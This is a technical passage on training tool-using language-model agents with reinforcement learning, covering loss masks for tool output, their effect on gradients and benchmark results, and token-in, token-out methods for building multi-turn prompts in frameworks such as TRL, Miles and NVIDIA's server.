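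One mask error remained after the March repair. If a tool's reply makes the conversation too long for the model, the code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* ends the rollout and keeps as much of the reply as the completion limit allows. It then fills the rest of the mask with ones, although a comment in the same file defines zero as the value for tool tokens. The original version had the same error with the values reversed. With a completion limit of 4,096 tokens and a 21-token call, the mask would be:

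| Segment | Tokens | Correct mask | Mask in the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Newline and part of the tool's reply | 4,075 | 0 | 1 |

TRL has an option to exclude truncated rollouts from the loss, which would normally hide the error. Without this option, more than 99% of the trained tokens in such a rollout would come from the environment.

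## What happens when tool output is left in the loss

When tool output is left in the loss, as in the truncated TRL rollout, the trainer treats each tool token as an action that raised or lowered the reward. The token's gradient term has the same form as a sampled token's, but its average over many rollouts is different because the token came from the tool, not the policy.

### Why only sampled tokens belong in the gradient

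The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the policy's tokens and the tool's tokens. In logarithms,

$$\log P_\theta(\text{rollout})=\sum_{t\ \text{sampled}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})+\sum_{t\ \text{from tool}}\log q(y_t),$$

where $q$ is the tool's own distribution. It depends on the call and on the tool's files or database, but not on the model's weights, $\theta$. The second sum therefore has no gradient. The exact gradient of the expected reward contains only the sampled tokens, which is what the loss mask selects.

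Sampled tokens also have a useful average. In any context $c$, the expected gradient of a sampled token's log-probability is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid c)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid c)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward changes the expected update by $-b$ times this quantity, which is zero. The trainer can therefore subtract a baseline to reduce noise without biasing the update. (GRPO's group mean includes the rollout's own reward, which only makes the expected update slightly smaller.)

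For a tool token, the expected gradient is

$$\sum_o q(o\mid c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid c).$$

This is the gradient for training a model to predict the tool's text. It is generally not zero unless the policy already predicts that text as well as it can, so subtracting a baseline now changes the expected gradient. The trainer also multiplies each term by the advantage, which can be negative.

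Suppose a tool answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, and the policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The average gradient on the softmax score for "yes" is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The effect on the policy depends on the sign of the advantage:

| Advantage | Average push on "yes" | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1/2 | +0.15 | The policy approaches 0.8 and the push fades |
| −1/2 | −0.15 | The policy moves away from 0.8 and the push grows |

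Once the probability of "yes" has fallen to 0.4, the push for the negative advantage is −0.2. Good rollouts therefore train the policy to write the tool's output, though this effect has a natural stopping point. Bad rollouts push the policy away from text it did not sample, and only clipping or a new batch of rollouts limits the movement. If the policy had sampled the answer itself, the average push would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in both rows.

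The two effects partly cancel if good and bad rollouts contain the same tool text in the same context. In a long task the tool text usually differs, because a better search query tends to return different passages as well as lead to a higher reward.

When tool output is left in the loss, a database agent trains largely on table rows. *ReToolSQL* warns that this would reward the policy for memorizing them. The paper's 69 training databases don't overlap with its evaluation databases, so memorized rows wouldn't help in evaluation. If the harness doesn't stop generation after a tool call, a policy that has learned to write tool output might also invent the result.

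Tool text can also produce unusually large gradients, because the gradient on a token's logit grows in magnitude as the token's probability falls. With an advantage of 1, the magnitude is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.999 for one with a probability of 0.001. A policy rarely samples tokens with such low probabilities, but a tool can return many of them. *Selective Rollout* (2026), a paper on stopping unpromising rollouts early, reports large spikes in the gradient norm when environments return unexpected text that isn't masked.

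A token's mask value should depend on whether the policy sampled it, regardless of its content. *R-Search* (2025) masks retrieved documents but trains on the evidence the policy writes after reading them. Training on that evidence would be correct even if the policy copied a sentence word for word. In Search-R1, the search-agent project of Jin and colleagues, the harness responds to an invalid action by adding "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." This text is in the first person, but the policy didn't sample it, so its tokens need a mask value of zero.

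### Two hundred sampled tokens and 1,800 tool tokens

Tool output also reduces the weight of the policy's own tokens. Take a rollout with 200 sampled tokens and 1,800 tool tokens, and a loss that divides by the number of tokens in the rollout:

| Loss | Weight of each sampled token | All sampled tokens | All tool tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct mask | 1/200 | 1 | 0 |
| No mask | 1/2,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
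| Mask in the sum but not in the divisor | 1/2,000 | 0.1 | 0 |

If nine tenths of a rollout's tokens are tool output, an unmasked loss puts nine tenths of its weight on text the policy did not write. If the mask is applied to the loss sum but not to the token count that divides it, the rollout's gradient has the right direction but is ten times too small.

AdamW rescales the gradient, which would largely undo the shrinkage if every rollout had the same proportion of tool output, but the proportion varies. A second rollout with 200 sampled tokens and no tool output would keep its full weight of 1/200 per token. If the model guesses the answer correctly in that rollout, each token gets ten times the weight of a token in an equally successful rollout where the model looked the answer up. The error therefore reinforces guessing more than tool use when both succeed. Jin and colleagues avoid this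 by counting only the model's tokens in the divisor.

### Ratios, penalties and entropy

The other parts of the objective need the mask as well. When each token has its own importance ratio, zeroing the tool tokens' loss terms also removes their ratios. But some objectives use one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. If the log ratio averages 0.2 over 200 sampled tokens and 0 over 1,800 tool tokens, the correct ratio is $e^{0.2}\approx 1.22$, which is above a clipping limit of 1.2. Including the tool tokens gives $e^{0.02}\approx 1.02$, so the trainer doesn't clip an update that it should. *ReToolSQL* computes both the ratio and the loss only where the mask is one.

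Many trainers add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model. On tool tokens, the penalty would keep the policy's predictions close to the reference model's on text that neither model has to write. The usual calculation also assumes that the policy sampled the tokens. If it did, the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities estimates the KL divergence, which is never negative. On tool tokens, that average only compares how well the models predict the tool's output, and it can be positive or negative. Jin and colleagues mask retrieved text in the KL term too when they train with GRPO. *R1-Searcher* (2025), another paper on search agents, also excludes retrieved documents from the loss calculation.

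An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several tokens, so that it keeps exploring. If the bonus included tool output, it would reward uncertainty about what the tool will return. Tool tokens also distort the measured entropy. If 90% of a rollout's tokens are tool tokens with an average entropy of 2.0, and the sampled tokens average 0.3, the average over the whole rollout is 1.83. If the sampled tokens' average then falls to 0.1, a sign that the policy has nearly stopped exploring, the overall average only falls to 1.81.

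Tool tokens that are masked out of the loss must stay in the model's input as context for later turns. The loss mask is therefore separate from the attention mask, which controls which earlier tokens the model can see. Gradients from the loss on later answers still pass through the model's processing of the tool output, so the policy can learn to use that output without being trained to generate it.

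### Search agents trained with and without a mask

Jin and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each search returned three passages from Wikipedia. They measured how often the model's answer exactly matched the reference on seven datasets, five of which were not in the training data.

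*ZeroSearch* (2025) made a similar comparison with LLaMA-3.2-3B, using a language model to simulate the search engine. The averages over the seven datasets were:

| Experiment | Model | With mask | Without mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3% | 26.2% |
| *ZeroSearch* | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 36.1% | 34.5% |

When the mask was removed, the 7B model's accuracy fell by a fifth, with lower scores on all seven datasets. The 3B model's accuracy fell less. The unmasked 3B model was slightly ahead on Musique (5.3% against 4.9%) and Bamboogle (10.4% against 8.8%), although Jin and colleagues describe masking as consistently better. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the gap there is two answers.

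The 7B model still learned from unmasked training. It scored 34.3%, compared with 27.6% for the same base model after reinforcement learning without search and 30.4% for an instruction-tuned model with no further training that received retrieved passages with each question. At 3B, these two baselines scored 22.9% and 27.0%, and the model trained without masking scored below the one given passages.

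*ZeroSearch* calls its drop significant, but it is only 1.5 points, and the versions with and without the mask score the same on Musique and Bamboogle. The drop in training reward without the mask was clearer. Neither paper reports how much results varied between repeated runs for this comparison, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

### A collapse with several tools

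Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw a much worse outcome in *Tool-Star*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to use a search engine, a web browser and a Python interpreter, first by supervised fine-tuning on about 54,000 examples and then with GRPO. When they removed the mask from tool results during GRPO, the reward quickly fell to −1 and stayed there.

A badly formatted rollout earns a reward of −1, a well-formatted one with a wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns a positive reward. An average of −1 therefore means that practically every rollout broke the required format. The average was above 0 when reinforcement learning started, so the model lost a formatting skill it already had. Because −1 is the lowest possible reward, the policy was not exploiting the reward function, although the paper calls this "strategy hacking".

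GRPO cannot use rewards to move the policy out of this state if every rollout in a group earns −1, because each reward then equals the group's mean and all the advantages are zero. A KL penalty could still pull the policy back towards a working model, but Dong, Chen and colleagues had set its coefficient to 0. The zero advantages and the lack of a KL penalty explain why the collapse lasted, but not how it began.

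They contrast their result with a single-tool study, *Agent models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which they say masking made no such difference. *Agent models* trained a 7B reasoning model to answer questions with a search tool, but it made its mask comparison during supervised fine-tuning. After two supervised stages, the second with the search results masked, the model's average exact-match score was 32.0%. After a third stage on the same mix of data, with the search results in the loss, the score was 31.3%.

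Supervised training gives every token a positive weight, so it can only make the tool's text more likely, as in the first row of the "yes" and "no" example. A small loss of accuracy in that setting doesn't show that the same tokens would do little harm in reinforcement learning.

The study's reinforcement learning also differs in that, in one version, the policy wrote its own imitation search results for the first 80 of 96 steps and used the real search engine for the last 16. The imitation results were sampled tokens, so their expected gradient was zero and training on them was legitimate. This version scored 33.4%, while a version that used real searches throughout and skipped the unmasked supervised stage scored 33.9%. The description of these reinforcement learning stages doesn't mention a mask, so the scores can't be used to measure the effect of removing one.

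Dong, Chen and colleagues suggest that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. This is possible because Python errors and web pages vary more than Wikipedia passages, but the team did not repeat the experiment with one tool. Search-R1 is a better single-tool comparison because Jin and colleagues removed the mask during reinforcement learning, and their models got worse without collapsing. However, their setup also differed in using PPO, a small KL penalty and no reward for format, and any of these differences could matter as much as the number of tools.

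### The critic still has to cross the tool's reply

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that masking alone doesn't solve the problem for PPO, which trains a critic to predict the final reward from the tokens so far. Each step within a response adds one token to the critic's input, but the last step of a turn also adds the tool's entire reply, which may be hundreds of tokens long. They argue that a critic trained on both kinds of step tends towards an average value, which makes the advantages less accurate.

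Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.3 just before a search call ends and 0.9 after the search has returned the answer. PPO's simplest advantage estimate is the change in predicted reward from one step to the next, so the end-of-turn marker gets +0.6, even though the search succeeded because of the words in the query. Turn-PPO instead treats the whole response as one action. Its critic makes a prediction at the end of each prompt or tool reply, and every token in the response gets the same advantage.

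This objection concerns how the critic estimates rewards, and it doesn't bring tool tokens back into the policy's loss. The expected reward after any list of tokens is still well defined, even if it is hard to learn. The problem also depends on PPO's settings. Jin and colleagues used settings at which the intermediate predictions cancel, so a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. The jump of 0.6 then doesn't affect the advantage, although errors in the critic's predictions still do.

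Li, Zhou and colleagues report that turn-PPO outperformed token-level PPO on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Turn-PPO also computes and clips ratios over whole responses, so the gain may not come from the critic alone. Their GRPO runs, which had no critic, often collapsed on both tasks even with environment tokens masked, so a correct mask does not guarantee stable training.

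### Predicting tool output on purpose

Several groups have argued that a mask discards useful information. A terminal's response shows what a command did, even when the rollout fails and its reward says little. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, keep the masked GRPO loss and add a separate loss for predicting terminal output:

$$L=L_{\text{GRPO}}(\text{sampled tokens})-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t\in O'}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

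Here $O$ is the set of environment tokens and $O'$ is the subset containing terminal output. The second term doesn't include the advantage, so it always makes the observed output more probable, whether the rollout succeeded or failed. Its weight is also small, at $\lambda=0.05$. In the unmasked rollout with 1,800 tool tokens, the tool's share of the weight was nine times the policy's.

Weights from 0.01 to 0.05 worked well. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into rollouts whose terminal output was easy to predict but useless. $O'$ excludes the harness's warnings about badly formatted commands because the model memorized them within about 60 steps.

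On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a Linux terminal, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 2.70% of single attempts after GRPO alone and in 5.17% after ECHO. For Qwen3-14B, the two rates were 5.17% and 10.79%. With five attempts at each task, the smaller model went from 12 successes to 23 out of 445. A version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations rose only from 7.64% to 7.87%, but it improved from 63.5% to 73.1% on a set of easier tasks held out from the training tasks.

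In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) moved the prediction loss to an earlier stage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal sessions, in which about 45% of the tokens were observations. They trained one version only on the agent's actions and the other on actions and observations with equal weight. They then trained both versions with the same GRPO setup, without an observation loss. For comparison, they also trained each version with ECHO.

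The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Supervised loss | GRPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@16 | ECHO pass@1 | ECHO pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | Actions | 5.6% | 18.0% | 5.9% | 18.0% |
| 4B | Actions and observations | 7.2% | 19.1% | 5.9% | 20.2% |
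| 8B | Actions | 12.3% | 23.6% | 9.6% | 25.8% |
| 8B | Actions and observations | 11.0% | 27.0% | 11.4% | 24.7% |

With ordinary GRPO, supervised training on observations improved both pass@1 and pass@16 for the 4B model. For the 8B model, it improved pass@16 but lowered pass@1. The standard errors are about half a point for pass@1 and 1.2 to 1.6 points for pass@16, and they cover variation between attempts by a trained model but not between training runs.

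ECHO lowered the pass@1 of the action-trained 8B model from 12.3% to 9.6%, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues found that it nearly doubled pass@1 for the untuned model. They saw only a small gain after expert demonstrations. Together, these results suggest that predicting terminal output helps most when a model has had little training on terminal tasks. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different training tasks and numbers of steps.

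Zhang, Makhija and colleagues also examined why the choice of supervised loss affects GRPO later. Early in fine-tuning, the gradients for actions and observations pointed in similar directions, but they soon became nearly perpendicular, so learning to act no longer improved the prediction of terminal output. The model trained only on actions ended up predicting that output worse than the base model did. The model trained on both kept more variety in its commands during GRPO. Raising the action-only model's sampling temperature to match that variety did not close the gap between the two models.

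Other designs train the model to predict only part of the tool output. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) uses one mask for the reinforcement learning loss and a second to limit observation prediction to selected steps, since many steps are repetitive. *Model What Matters* (2026) selects the parts of an observation that are relevant to the policy's next response and adjusts their weight according to how confidently the model predicts them.

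*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) questions whether the next observation is the right prediction target, because an environment may return a lot of text that is irrelevant to the next decision. It instead builds targets from what the policy needs to know at that point. In two environments, this raised success rates by up to 6.3 and 6.2 percentage points over predicting the next observation.

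## Keeping the sampled tokens and adding only new ones

Retokenization drift, reformatted tool calls and many mask errors occur because the training program discards the sampled tokens and later reconstructs them from text. Token-in, token-out (TITO) designs keep the tokens instead. The sampler takes and returns token IDs, and everything the policy has written stays in the next prompt exactly as sampled. Hugging Face summarizes the design as never re-encoding tokens after decoding them.

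### One list that only grows

The loop below follows the one Hugging Face gives, with the loss mask and the sampler's log-probabilities written out.

```
tokens   = encode(template(system text, question))
mask     = [0] * len(tokens)
logprobs = [0] * len(tokens)

repeat:
    new, lp   = sample(tokens)            # until the end-of-turn marker
    tokens   += new
    mask     += [1] * len(new)
    logprobs += lp

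    call = parse(decode(new))             # only to find out which tool to run
    if there is no call: stop

    reply     = encode_reply(run(call))   # only the new tool message
    tokens   += reply
    mask     += [0] * len(reply)
    logprobs += [0] * len(reply)

update(tokens, mask, logprobs, reward)
```

The program still decodes each response to find out which tool to run, but the decoded text never goes back into the prompt. If a parser turns the word "false" into a Python boolean, the tool receives the boolean and the list keeps the tokens for "false". A word sampled as non-canonical tokens, such as H + AVING, also stays in the list as those tokens.

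The trainer can use the stored log-probabilities to correct for numerical differences between itself and the sampler. The zeros among them are placeholders for tokens the policy didn't sample. Hugging Face's TRL library multiplies the difference between the trainer's and sampler's log-probabilities by the mask, so the placeholders don't affect the update.

LMSYS defines token-in, token-out by the property that this loop guarantees. If $p_n$ is the prompt of turn $n$ and $a_n$ is the policy's response, the next prompt has to be

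$$p_{n+1}=p_n\,\|\,a_n\,\|\,\Delta_{n+1},$$

where $\Delta_{n+1}$ contains only new tokens from the tool, the harness and the template. One turn's prompt and response are then an exact prefix of the next turn's prompt. This is the prefix condition.

A rollout that meets the condition throughout can go to the trainer as a single sequence. At every break, the trainer has to start another sequence, which repeats the earlier tokens as context. In Prime Intellect's example of five equal-length turns with a break at every boundary, the trainer processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 turn-lengths instead of 5. For $T$ such turns, it processes $(T+1)/2$ times as much as it would without breaks, or about 20 times as much for a software-repair task with 40 turns. Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension*, a page about the company's training library, calls the same condition the extension property and says that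 meeting it makes processing grow linearly instead of quadratically.

### Finding the new tokens with a dummy conversation

Only `encode_reply` still needs the chat template in this loop. The calculator returns "4", which must be wrapped in the template's markers and followed by the opening of the model's next message. The template can only render a list of messages, and rendering the actual conversation would rewrite the model's earlier turns.

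Hugging Face therefore renders a short invented conversation twice, with and without the tool's reply, and keeps the difference:

```
dummy  = [a user message, an assistant message with a tool call]
before = encode(template(dummy))
after  = encode(template(dummy + [tool reply], open next message))
reply  = after[len(before):]
```

For the calculator's "4", the difference is 18 tokens. Three open a message, ten hold the digit with its tags and newlines, two close the message, and three open the assistant's next message. The invented question and call don't need to resemble the real ones, because the subtraction removes their tokens.

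Hugging Face's dummy conversation works like the verl developer's fixed one, except that it ends with a tool call, as the real conversation does just before a tool replies.

The subtraction gives the right tokens only if `after` begins with everything in `before`. Qwen3's original template doesn't meet this condition, because it drops its empty reasoning block once the tool's reply follows the call. If the block takes four tokens, the cut falls four tokens too late. The reply loses the three tokens that open its message and the start of its first tag, so the policy would read the tool's text as a continuation of the call, and the program would raise no error.

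### A test for chat templates

To find such templates, Hugging Face renders the two dummy conversations and checks that the longer token list starts with the shorter one. The test is twelve lines long, takes milliseconds and needs only the tokenizer. This is the test, mentioned earlier, that 18 of 19 model families passed, among them Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and GLM-5. Changing one line of the original Qwen3 template fixes the exception:

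```
- {%- if loop.last or (not loop.last and reasoning_content) %}
+ {%- if true %}
```

The old line prints the reasoning block only if the turn is the last one or contains reasoning, and the new line always prints it. Hugging Face says the change adds no overhead at inference. That is true of the computation, apart from a few tokens, but a team that deploys the model with the original template would give it histories without the empty blocks it trained on.

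The edited line also sits inside another condition, which removes reasoning from turns before the latest user question. The one-line fix therefore stops protecting a rollout once the harness adds a new user message. The Qwen3 template that Hugging Face ships with TRL drops both conditions, so it always prints the reasoning. TRL changes the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 templates in the same way, although both families passed the test. They passed because the test never adds a user message.

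Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* defines a prefix-preserving template more broadly, as one that renders earlier messages the same way no matter which messages follow. A team whose harness sends user or system messages should test its template against this broader definition, using one dummy conversation for each kind of message the harness can add and including some reasoning in the assistant's turn. TRL automatically swaps in its corrected templates for the model families it recognizes, but users have to correct any others themselves.

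qgallouedec's fix to TRL's tool loop also removed a check that each new prompt began with the earlier tokens. The stated reason was that joining the token lists guarantees this, which is true for the real conversation. But the tokens for the tool's reply still come from subtracting one dummy rendering from another, so the template must still make the longer rendering begin with the shorter one.

### Repairs where old and new tokens meet

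A template can pass and the join can still be wrong, as the newline after Qwen's end-of-turn marker shows. In the dummy conversation, that newline is the last token of `before`, so the subtraction removes it. In the real rollout, the policy never sampled it, so it isn't in the list either. With the code that Hugging Face prints, the calculator rollout would have 75 tokens before the final answer instead of 76:

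| Where the cut falls in the dummy | New tokens | List after the tool's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the newline | 18 | 75 |
| After the end-of-turn marker | 19 | 76 |

The sampler and the trainer would both use the 75-token list, so each sampled token would still get the right credit. But the policy would train on a format that its template never produces, and the error would occur 300 times in a rollout with 300 tool calls.

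Miles, the framework that LMSYS describes, appends the missing newline to its list before adding the difference. Another solution is to cut the dummy just after its last end-of-turn marker, so anything the template writes after the marker counts as new. Prime Intellect's version of the dummy method moved the cut back by an adjustable number of tokens.

GLM-4.7 needs the marker replacement mentioned earlier. It ends its turn with one marker if it expects a user message and another if it expects a tool reply, and its guess can be wrong:

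| Policy samples | Harness sends | Token in the list | Loss mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool marker | Tool reply | Tool marker, as sampled | 1 |
| User marker | Tool reply | Tool marker, replaced | 0 |
| Tool marker | User message | User marker, replaced | 0 |

The last row can occur when a harness can't parse a tool call and reports the failure in a user message. Miles makes the replacement before the sampler continues, so the policy's context contains a marker that fits the message after it. Masking the replacement loses little, since it leaves only one of the policy's choices out of the update.

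### Turns that hit a length limit

A turn that reaches a length limit has no end-of-turn marker. Hugging Face and Prime Intellect disagree about how much this matters, but they are considering different limits. Hugging Face discusses the limit on the whole sequence. A rollout that reaches this limit has no room for more tokens, so it ends and the token list stays unchanged. The trainer can use an unfinished tool call like any other sampled text.

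Prime Intellect discusses what happens when a policy reaches its token limit for a turn, say 1,000 tokens, in the middle of a tool call. The harness can still reply that the call was incomplete and let the policy try again. The next prompt then needs an end-of-turn marker that the policy never sampled, and a dummy conversation can't show where the real turn broke off. In this case, Prime Intellect's first implementation fell back to sending the conversation as messages, which brought back all the errors that the token list had prevented. Its later library avoids this by adding the right marker for each model family and masking it.

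Either way, the program has to detect how a turn ended. The parser in Thinking Machines' library reports whether each response ended with the expected stop marker, with a general end-of-sequence token, or without a clean ending. Miles uses the simpler approach in sessions that can branch. According to *Miles v0.1*, a branch can't continue if its last response stopped at the length limit.

### Freezing a rewritten history

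Compaction, deleted reasoning and sub-agent summaries break the prefix condition by design, so no repair at the join can restore it. Hugging Face's workaround is to find the last point where the history was rewritten, treat everything up to and including that point as a prompt, and set its loss mask to zero. The later turns again form one unbroken sequence, and the trainer trains only on those.

The loss of data can be severe. Take a rollout of 40 turns with 500 sampled tokens in each, not counting any summaries:

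| Change to the history | Last change | Sampled tokens trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 20,000 |
| Summaries after turns 15 and 30 | before turn 31 | 5,000 |
| Old reasoning deleted before every turn | before turn 40 | 500 |

Hugging Face warns that a long rollout may leave only its last few hundred tokens for training. Choices made early in a task, such as which files to open, never receive credit if a rewrite always follows them. If the policy writes its own summaries, freezing masks those too, so the policy can't learn from the reward which details to keep.

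Hugging Face justifies freezing by calling the objective undefined after a rewrite, since the policy never generated the new history. This is right if the turns are treated as a single continuous sequence, which never existed in the rollout. The earlier turns may still be usable separately, because every response has a definite probability given the prompt the sampler received. A harness that rewrites history can count as part of the environment, like the user and the tools, whose text the policy doesn't generate either.

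Fireworks uses this fact. When a new prompt departs from the recorded tokens, its software closes the current training sample and starts another from the new prompt. It treats the prompt as masked context, keeps the responses on both sides of the split trainable, and gives every sample the rollout's reward and advantage. In the example, this would train on all 20,000 tokens, using 3 samples in the summary case or 40 in the deleted-reasoning case. Freezing is simpler and takes less compute, but it discards data even though the mathematics doesn't require this.

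### Dummy conversations or hand-written renderers

Prime Intellect first used a method close to Hugging Face's, then abandoned it. The method placed the new messages after a dummy assistant message, rendered the result and subtracted the rendering of the dummy alone. Prime Intellect reports that this mostly removed the errors from parsing and re-encoding. But a template's output can depend on the whole conversation, which the dummy changes. Sometimes rendering stopped with an error, as when Qwen3.5-style templates reported a missing user query. At other times the method returned reasonable-looking text whose tokens didn't correctly continue the earlier ones.

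The visible failure is weak evidence against Hugging Face's version because its dummy conversation begins with a user message. The silent failures matter more, but Prime Intellect gives no example, so it is unclear how many Hugging Face's test would catch.

The test would miss some errors. Suppose a template prints the called function's name next to the tool's reply, and takes that name from the preceding assistant message. If the dummy message calls a function named "dummy", every tool reply in the real rollout would be labeled "dummy". The template would still pass the test, because adding the reply doesn't alter any earlier text. A developer who knew about the problem could avoid it by copying the real function's name into the dummy call.

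Prime Intellect handles this with a renderer, an object with hand-written Python code for one model family's format. Its central function takes the previous prompt's tokens, the sampled tokens and the new messages, and returns the next prompt. It finds the marker that closed the last turn, or adds one if the turn was cut short. It rejects any new message from the assistant, since rendering one would replace sampled text. Then it writes the new messages in that model family's format.

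If the function can't confirm that the new prompt safely extends the old one, it returns nothing and the caller has to render the full conversation. That fallback starts from the decoded text of the sampled tokens, not from a parsed message. This prevents a parser from changing "false" to "False", but re-encoding the text can still move token boundaries.

Someone has to write a renderer for every new model family and revise it when the template changes. *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization* describes a similar problem in verl, whose first version kept a hand-written list of the tokens that popular templates put around messages. Matching every space and newline was error-prone, and the list needed an update for each new model, so the developer replaced it with a dummy conversation.

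Hugging Face is right that most of the problems Prime Intellect lists, such as changed spacing and shifted token boundaries, affect only programs that re-encode the policy's text. Keeping the sampled tokens avoids these problems without a renderer. A generic difference is enough for many models if the harness adds only tool replies and ends a rollout when it reaches the length limit, and if the cut falls at the end-of-turn marker.

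But the claim that the template test is the only requirement is too strong. The test does not catch the missing newline and would not catch GLM's sampled role markers, because it compares two dummy renderings and does not check the last token the policy sampled. Prime Intellect is right that handling these cases requires knowledge of the particular model. Hugging Face also accepts that a renderer may be the only option when the sampler's interface takes messages instead of tokens.

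The model-specific part can be small, as in Miles, which uses the dummy method for every model family and adds a short override where the join needs a repair. According to LMSYS, supporting a new model usually takes a corrected template and a few lines of code. Miles also runs its tests twice, first on rendered conversations and then with a live model. *Miles v0.1* explains that a template can pass on its own and still fail once a real parser processes the model's output. Neither Hugging Face nor Prime Intellect reports a training run that compares their methods, so the choice depends on how much maintenance a team can take on and how unusual its harness is.

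### A server that keeps the tokens for the harness

The loop at the start of this section needs a harness that can handle tokens, whereas most existing agents send and receive messages. Miles puts a session server between the harness and the sampler, so the harness doesn't have to change. The calculator rollout would go as follows:

1. The harness sends the system message and the question. The server renders them into 36 tokens and passes these to the sampler.
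2. The sampler returns 21 tokens. The server stores all 57 with the sampled tokens' log-probabilities, and sends the harness an ordinary message with a parsed tool call.
3. The harness runs the calculator and sends back its whole list of messages, perhaps with different spacing in the call.
4. The server recognizes the earlier messages and retrieves the 57 stored tokens. It encodes only the calculator's reply, adds the missing newline, and gives the sampler 76 tokens.

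The server uses the harness's copy of the call only to find the stored tokens, so the copy's changed spacing never reaches the model. If the harness includes its own token fields, the server overrides them.

Everything depends on recognizing a message correctly. Miles has three built-in settings, which differ in how much of a message has to match. The table shows how each would treat two changes to an earlier tool call:

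| Setting | Parts that must match | New spacing in the arguments | A different file in the arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strictest, the default | role, text, reasoning and tool calls | no match | no match |
| Middle | the same, but arguments only by their JSON content | match | no match |
| Loosest | role and visible text | match | match |

If a harness only reformats its calls, the strictest setting discards the stored tokens needlessly, and the middle setting is enough to keep them. The loosest setting is dangerous for tool calls because they often have no visible text, so any two of them match. Suppose the policy asks to open a.py, and the harness changes the request to b.py and returns that file. The stored tokens still show a request for a.py, followed by the contents of b.py. *Miles v0.1* warns that such a mismatch raises no error.

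When messages don't match, a linear session lets the harness retry its latest turn but rejects any earlier change, so it always produces one training sequence. A branching session instead keeps every version of the history in a tree. It attaches each request at the deepest point where the messages match, and each selected end of a branch becomes a training sequence. Branching sessions suit programs such as Claude Code that compact their context during a task.

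The user also has to declare which kinds of message the harness will add after the policy's first turn. LMSYS lists three supported sets: tool replies alone; tool and user messages; or tool, user and system messages. Miles selects a template that leaves earlier text unchanged when those messages are added, with the deletion of old reasoning turned off. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, Miles supports only tool replies. The server doesn't handle images yet.

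*Router, SessionRouter, and TITO*, part of the documentation for the training framework PSRL, describes a similar server for agents whose code the trainer can't change, such as mini-SWE-agent. Other systems keep the record elsewhere. Fireworks runs a small recording program inside each agent's sandbox, so there is no central server to operate and a crash affects only one rollout. In *ProRL Agent*, each message carries its own token IDs and log-probabilities, and the rollout software joins the IDs directly when it builds the next prompt.

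### Splicing the original tokens into the prompt

NVIDIA repairs the prompt instead of building it from new tokens alone. Its server renders and encodes the full list of messages, as an ordinary chat service would, and then replaces the part that the model has already processed. Suppose re-encoding splits one token of the calculator call, so the call has 22 tokens instead of 21. The server works with three lists:

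| List | Contents | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | prompt and call, exactly as sampled | 57 |
| Re-rendered history | prompt and call, with the template's newline | 59 |
| Re-rendered prompt | the same, then the calculator's reply and the next opening | 77 |

The server uses the re-rendered history to find where the old part of the prompt ends. This is the end-of-turn marker that closes the call, at position 58 of the re-rendered prompt. The server replaces everything up to and including that marker with the 57 original tokens and keeps the 19 tokens after it, which gives the correct total of 76. The newline after the marker is one of those 19 tokens, so it needs no separate repair.

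Rendering the real conversation instead of a dummy also gives the correct text when it depends on earlier messages, as a function's name can. However, this method encodes the entire history at every turn and discards most of the result. As with the dummy difference, the re-rendered history must be an exact prefix of the re-rendered prompt, so NVIDIA turns off the deletion of old reasoning in the template. The splice isn't suitable for a harness that deliberately rewrites earlier turns, because it would put the old text back.

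Miles and NVIDIA both restore the original tokens before the sampler runs, so the model really reads them. Restoring them afterwards, when assembling the training data, gives a different result. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, FUN had a probability of 0.25 after H + AVING and 0.40 after HAV + ING. Suppose the policy writes H + AVING at the end of one turn and FUN at the start of the next:

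| Original tokens restored | Tokens trained for HAVING | Sampler's probability for FUN | Trainer's probability for FUN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before sampling FUN | H + AVING | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After sampling FUN | H + AVING | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Never | HAV + ING | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Only the first row has both the right tokens for HAVING and the right context for FUN.

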